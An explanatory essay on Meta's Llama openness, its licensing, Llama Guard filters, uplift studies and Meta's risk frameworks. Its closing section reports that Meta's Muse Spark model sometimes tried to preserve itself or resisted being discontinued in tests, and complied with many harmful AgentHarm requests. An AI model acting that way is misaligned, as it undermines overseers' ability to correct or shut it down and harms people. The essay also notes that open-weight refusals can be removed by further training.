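The Initiative also complained that newer Llama licences exclude people in the European Union. This was too broad, since the exclusion covers only the models that handle images as well as text, and Europeans may still use finished products that contain them. The exclusion began with Llama 3.2, the release Srinivasan was on the podcast to discuss, so a European company could not get a licence to build on the 11B and 90B models he was recommending to developers.

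In the EU the label also has legal consequences. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that to qualify, a model's licence must allow unrestricted access, use, modification and distribution, and its developer must publish the weights and architecture details and not make money from the model, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, notes that a licence without any one of those four rights doesn't qualify, though a developer may take reasonable safety measures such as verifying users. Llama's licence would probably fail because of its user limit alone.

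Whether Meta's licence qualifies as open source under the EU AI Act makes little difference for the 405B model. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and Meta used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model would lose most of the benefit of open-source status under any licence. The 8B and 70B models are below the threshold, so Meta would gain something from releasing them under a qualifying licence.

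Creative Commons is a good precedent for Srinivasan's view that a new kind of work may need new licences. But Creative Commons licences were written by an independent non-profit for any author to use, while Meta wrote the Llama licence for its own models and can change it with each release. Creative Commons also puts the restrictions in the licence names. A photographer who forbids commercial use has to choose a licence marked "NonCommercial", which Creative Commons does not count among its "free culture" licences. AI developers who followed this example would have a separate name for models that anyone can download but not everyone can use freely. "Open-weight" already serves that purpose, and Sidhu had used nearly the same words in his question.

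Srinivasan didn't explain why Meta should keep using the disputed term while the community was still deciding, or which of Llama's restrictions he thought a new standard should permit. By August 2026, Meta's FAQ included the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta described the licence as a "bespoke commercial license" without answering yes or no.

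## How he answered questions about misuse, regulation and trust

Late in the interview on The TED AI Show, Sidhu asked what Meta did to prevent people from misusing Llama. Srinivasan said Meta gives developers the choice and control "to do the right thing". He said it considers the safety of the whole system around a model, not just the model itself. He also said Meta works on safety from the first plans for a model to the finished product, because safety isn't something to "bolt on at the end".

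He spent most of his answer on the second part, which he called Meta's most critical choice. Meta trains Llama to refuse many harmful requests, but he said a model with every restriction built in would be too inflexible for developers. So Meta also released Llama Guard, a separate model that checks Llama's inputs and outputs.

### A tutoring app and a dating app

Srinivasan gave the example of two apps for college students, one for tutoring and one for dating, which need different limits. Llama Guard can check a student's message before Llama receives it and check Llama's answer before the student sees it.

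Llama Guard 3, which Meta released with the 405B model, is an 8B Llama that Meta fine-tuned to recognise 14 kinds of harmful content. Developers can turn the check for each kind on or off. The tutoring company might block all sexual content, while the dating company might allow some of it and keep the checks for violent crime and child exploitation. Srinivasan also wanted the two apps to differ in tone, but Llama Guard only classifies text, so the companies would have to set the tone by instructing or fine-tuning Llama itself.

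Meta measured how the filters changed the 405B model's answers to English prompts in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*:

| What Llama Guard checks | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 76% fewer | 95% more |
| Answers | 75% fewer | 25% more |
| Both | 86% fewer | 102% more |

Checking only the answers gives most of the benefit with about a quarter of the extra refusals, so, as Srinivasan said, the best setting depends on the app. The filters were weaker in other languages. With both checks on, harmful answers fell by 48% in Italian and 51% in Thai. Meta used private test prompts and acknowledged that outsiders can't reproduce its figures.

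### People who leave the filters off

The two companies use Llama Guard because they want to protect the students. A person who downloads Llama to commit fraud can run it without Llama Guard. The refusals Meta trained into the model are harder to avoid, but further training can weaken or remove them, and Srinivasan recommended open weights partly because they allow further training. Meta also can't recall the copies people already have. Its acceptable use policy forbids fraud but is unlikely to stop a fraudster.

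Srinivasan never addressed this objection. When Sidhu asked about misuse, Srinivasan talked about developers who want to behave well. He came closest when he mentioned that cloud providers also deploy the filters, but someone with the right hardware doesn't need a cloud provider. Meta's security researchers left the same gap in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which says that "benign cloud hosting services" could reduce some of Llama's risks by monitoring its use and running Llama Guard.

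He could have given better replies. Closed models can be misused too, since users keep finding prompts that get around their refusals. And the danger of an open model depends on how much it adds to what people can already do with a search engine or another model. If Llama adds very little, it matters much less that someone can remove its filters. Meta relied on this second argument when it released the 405B model, and ran experiments to test it.

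### Meta's tests of the 405B model

For the hacking study, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security (breaking into computer systems), and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with only the internet for help, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405B model.

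With Llama, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

This is good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a moderate one. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, and the novices' 22% gain may have been real. Everyone also used Llama in the second hour, when they had already had some practice. On the other hand, some volunteers were running late for meetings by then, which may have hidden a benefit.

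The researchers also had the 70B and 405B models try to attack a Windows machine on their own. The models found open network ports, but all their attempts to exploit a weakness failed. But the team did not fine-tune the models for hacking or give them more elaborate tools, and an attacker with the weights can do both.

A third test, of phishing, was better suited to an open release because the researchers used a version of Llama without safety training, which is close to what a determined criminal would have. They asked it to gain simulated victims' trust and persuade them to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, human graders gave the 405B model an average of 2.62 and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. The graders saw only ten cases per model, but the scores support Meta's claim that Llama was no more dangerous for phishing than models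 people could already use.

Meta gave teams of two six hours to plan a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams used the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and likelihood of success.

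The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. This was true for each model (70B and 405B) and each type of attack (chemical and biological). Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

This study had a separate control group, which makes its design better than the hacking study's, but Meta published much less about the results. Meta said it had checked in advance that the sample was large enough, but it didn't publish the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't tell how small a benefit the study could have detected. It also didn't say whether the teams used a version of Llama that could still refuse their requests. The teams only wrote plans, so the study couldn't measure how much Llama would help someone working in a laboratory.

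Other research at the time had similar findings. In a RAND Corporation study with 45 participants, teams that had a language model did not produce significantly better plans for biological attacks than teams with only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of such work, reported that no study making this comparison had found a significant increase in risk. But RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and the field had no well-defined criteria for these studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) was meant to provide them.

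Meta therefore had reasonable evidence for releasing the 405B model in July 2024. That evidence covered only the abilities of that generation of models, so Meta would need to run new tests on each stronger model.

### Llama in Chinese military research

About two weeks after the podcast episode came out, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool intended to process intelligence and help with operational decisions, on a year-old 13B Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but the researchers had the weights and could use them without Meta's permission. Meyer (2024) noted in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

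Meta replied that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant. It said China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies. That is a fair reply about a weak model with many substitutes, but it would be a poor one if the model were the strongest available, as Meta wanted Llama to be.

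A few days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to the US government, including the military, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls on AI.

### When Meta would withhold a model

Srinivasan told Sidhu that Llama would stay open and didn't mention any danger that would change that. Four months later, Meta published conditions under which it would withhold a model. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) defined three levels of risk for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, Meta revised the rules in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control over AI systems.

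| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |
| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Stop development if Meta can't reduce the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels |

Under the 2025 rules, a model was high-risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophe, for example by helping a small group with little skill make a known chemical weapon. It was critical only if the attack would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this would let two companies with equally dangerous models each avoid the critical level by pointing to the other's model. Meta set no numerical limits because it thought the science of testing wasn't good enough, and it left the final judgement to senior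 staff. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticised the commitments as very high-level and the proposed safeguards as unpromising.

The change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is less of a retreat than it looks, because Meta could already release a high-risk model under the 2025 rules once it had reduced the risk to moderate. In both versions, whether Meta can release such a model depends heavily on which safeguards it counts.

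Meta soon had to apply the new rules. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states that the model Meta kept closed in April 2026 probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitored users for persistent or long-term misuse. In July, Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity.

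Monitoring works when Meta runs the model. In October 2026 it released the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as PyTorch confirmed, and it can't monitor people who run their own copies. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open and closed models, and that the company also filters the data a model learns from. Filtering is probably the safeguard that best survives a download, because a user would have to teach the model what it never learned. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, proposes releasing models in tiers, with decisions about openness based on demonstrated safety. The developer of an open model would then have to show that it stays safe when someone tries to remove the safeguards.

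### Regulation

Sidhu asked whether openness was partly a way to keep ahead of regulators, since no central authority controls a model after its release. Srinivasan replied that in some ways it was "actually the opposite". He said that a government might want a national model that it controls, and might already know open source from using Linux. He said it would then talk to Meta, which he described as the only company with a long-term commitment to open models. Meta could use those conversations to educate policymakers and explain why the technology should stay open.

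Srinivasan was right that governments can benefit from open weights, since they can run and test Llama without depending on Meta. But this doesn't answer Sidhu's question about oversight. A regulator can order OpenAI to withdraw a model from its servers, but ordering Meta to withdraw Llama wouldn't remove the copies that other people hold.

Srinivasan himself said Meta would also use these conversations to argue for a policy that suited it. Meta later went well beyond educating policymakers. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, it had created four political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) to fight state AI regulation, and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor, but the spending figure comes from The New York Times.

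### Trust

Sidhu then listed accusations against Meta, including that it had influenced elections, misused personal data and spread misinformation, and asked why anyone should trust it with AI. Srinivasan acknowledged "our fair share of mistakes". He said that companies earn trust by giving people choice and control, and that open release lets the community see how Meta builds and deploys Llama.

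Outsiders can use the weights to measure Llama's biases, check Meta's benchmark scores and study the calculations behind an answer. Meta can't quietly change the copy they are testing. It also described its training methods at length and published the automated parts of its security tests.

But Sidhu's question was about the company's conduct, and people can learn little about that from the weights. They can't tell which texts Meta used for training, why it decided to release a model, or what it does with people's conversations. The public weights may also have differed from those behind Meta AI, the company's own chatbot, which people used on WhatsApp. Srinivasan had said earlier in the interview that Meta's product teams fine-tune Llama and put "customized versions" into Meta AI. In April 2026 Meta moved the chatbot to Muse Spark, a closed model.

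### What keeps him awake

Near the end, Sidhu asked what excited Srinivasan about the next decade and what worried him. He said the two might be closely linked. He expected models to understand every medium that people use, to reason and plan as people do, and to act on their own. He gave the example of an assistant that keeps refreshing a ticket website so that his daughter can go to a concert. He expected later models to act in the physical world too. He worried about developing such powerful systems without the right guardrails or enough attention to what people need, especially because his own team was responsible for releasing Llama.

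He didn't name a particular disaster or say what the guardrails should be. A filter that checks one message at a time may not be enough, because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. Meta's 2026 framework treats loss of control as a separate danger, which the 2025 version did not. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

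Meta rated this risk as moderate or lower for Muse Spark, which still had limited ability to work independently. But in controlled tests, the model sometimes tried to preserve itself or resisted being discontinued. It also complied with 26% of the harmful requests in AgentHarm, a test of misuse in multi-step tasks, compared with 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
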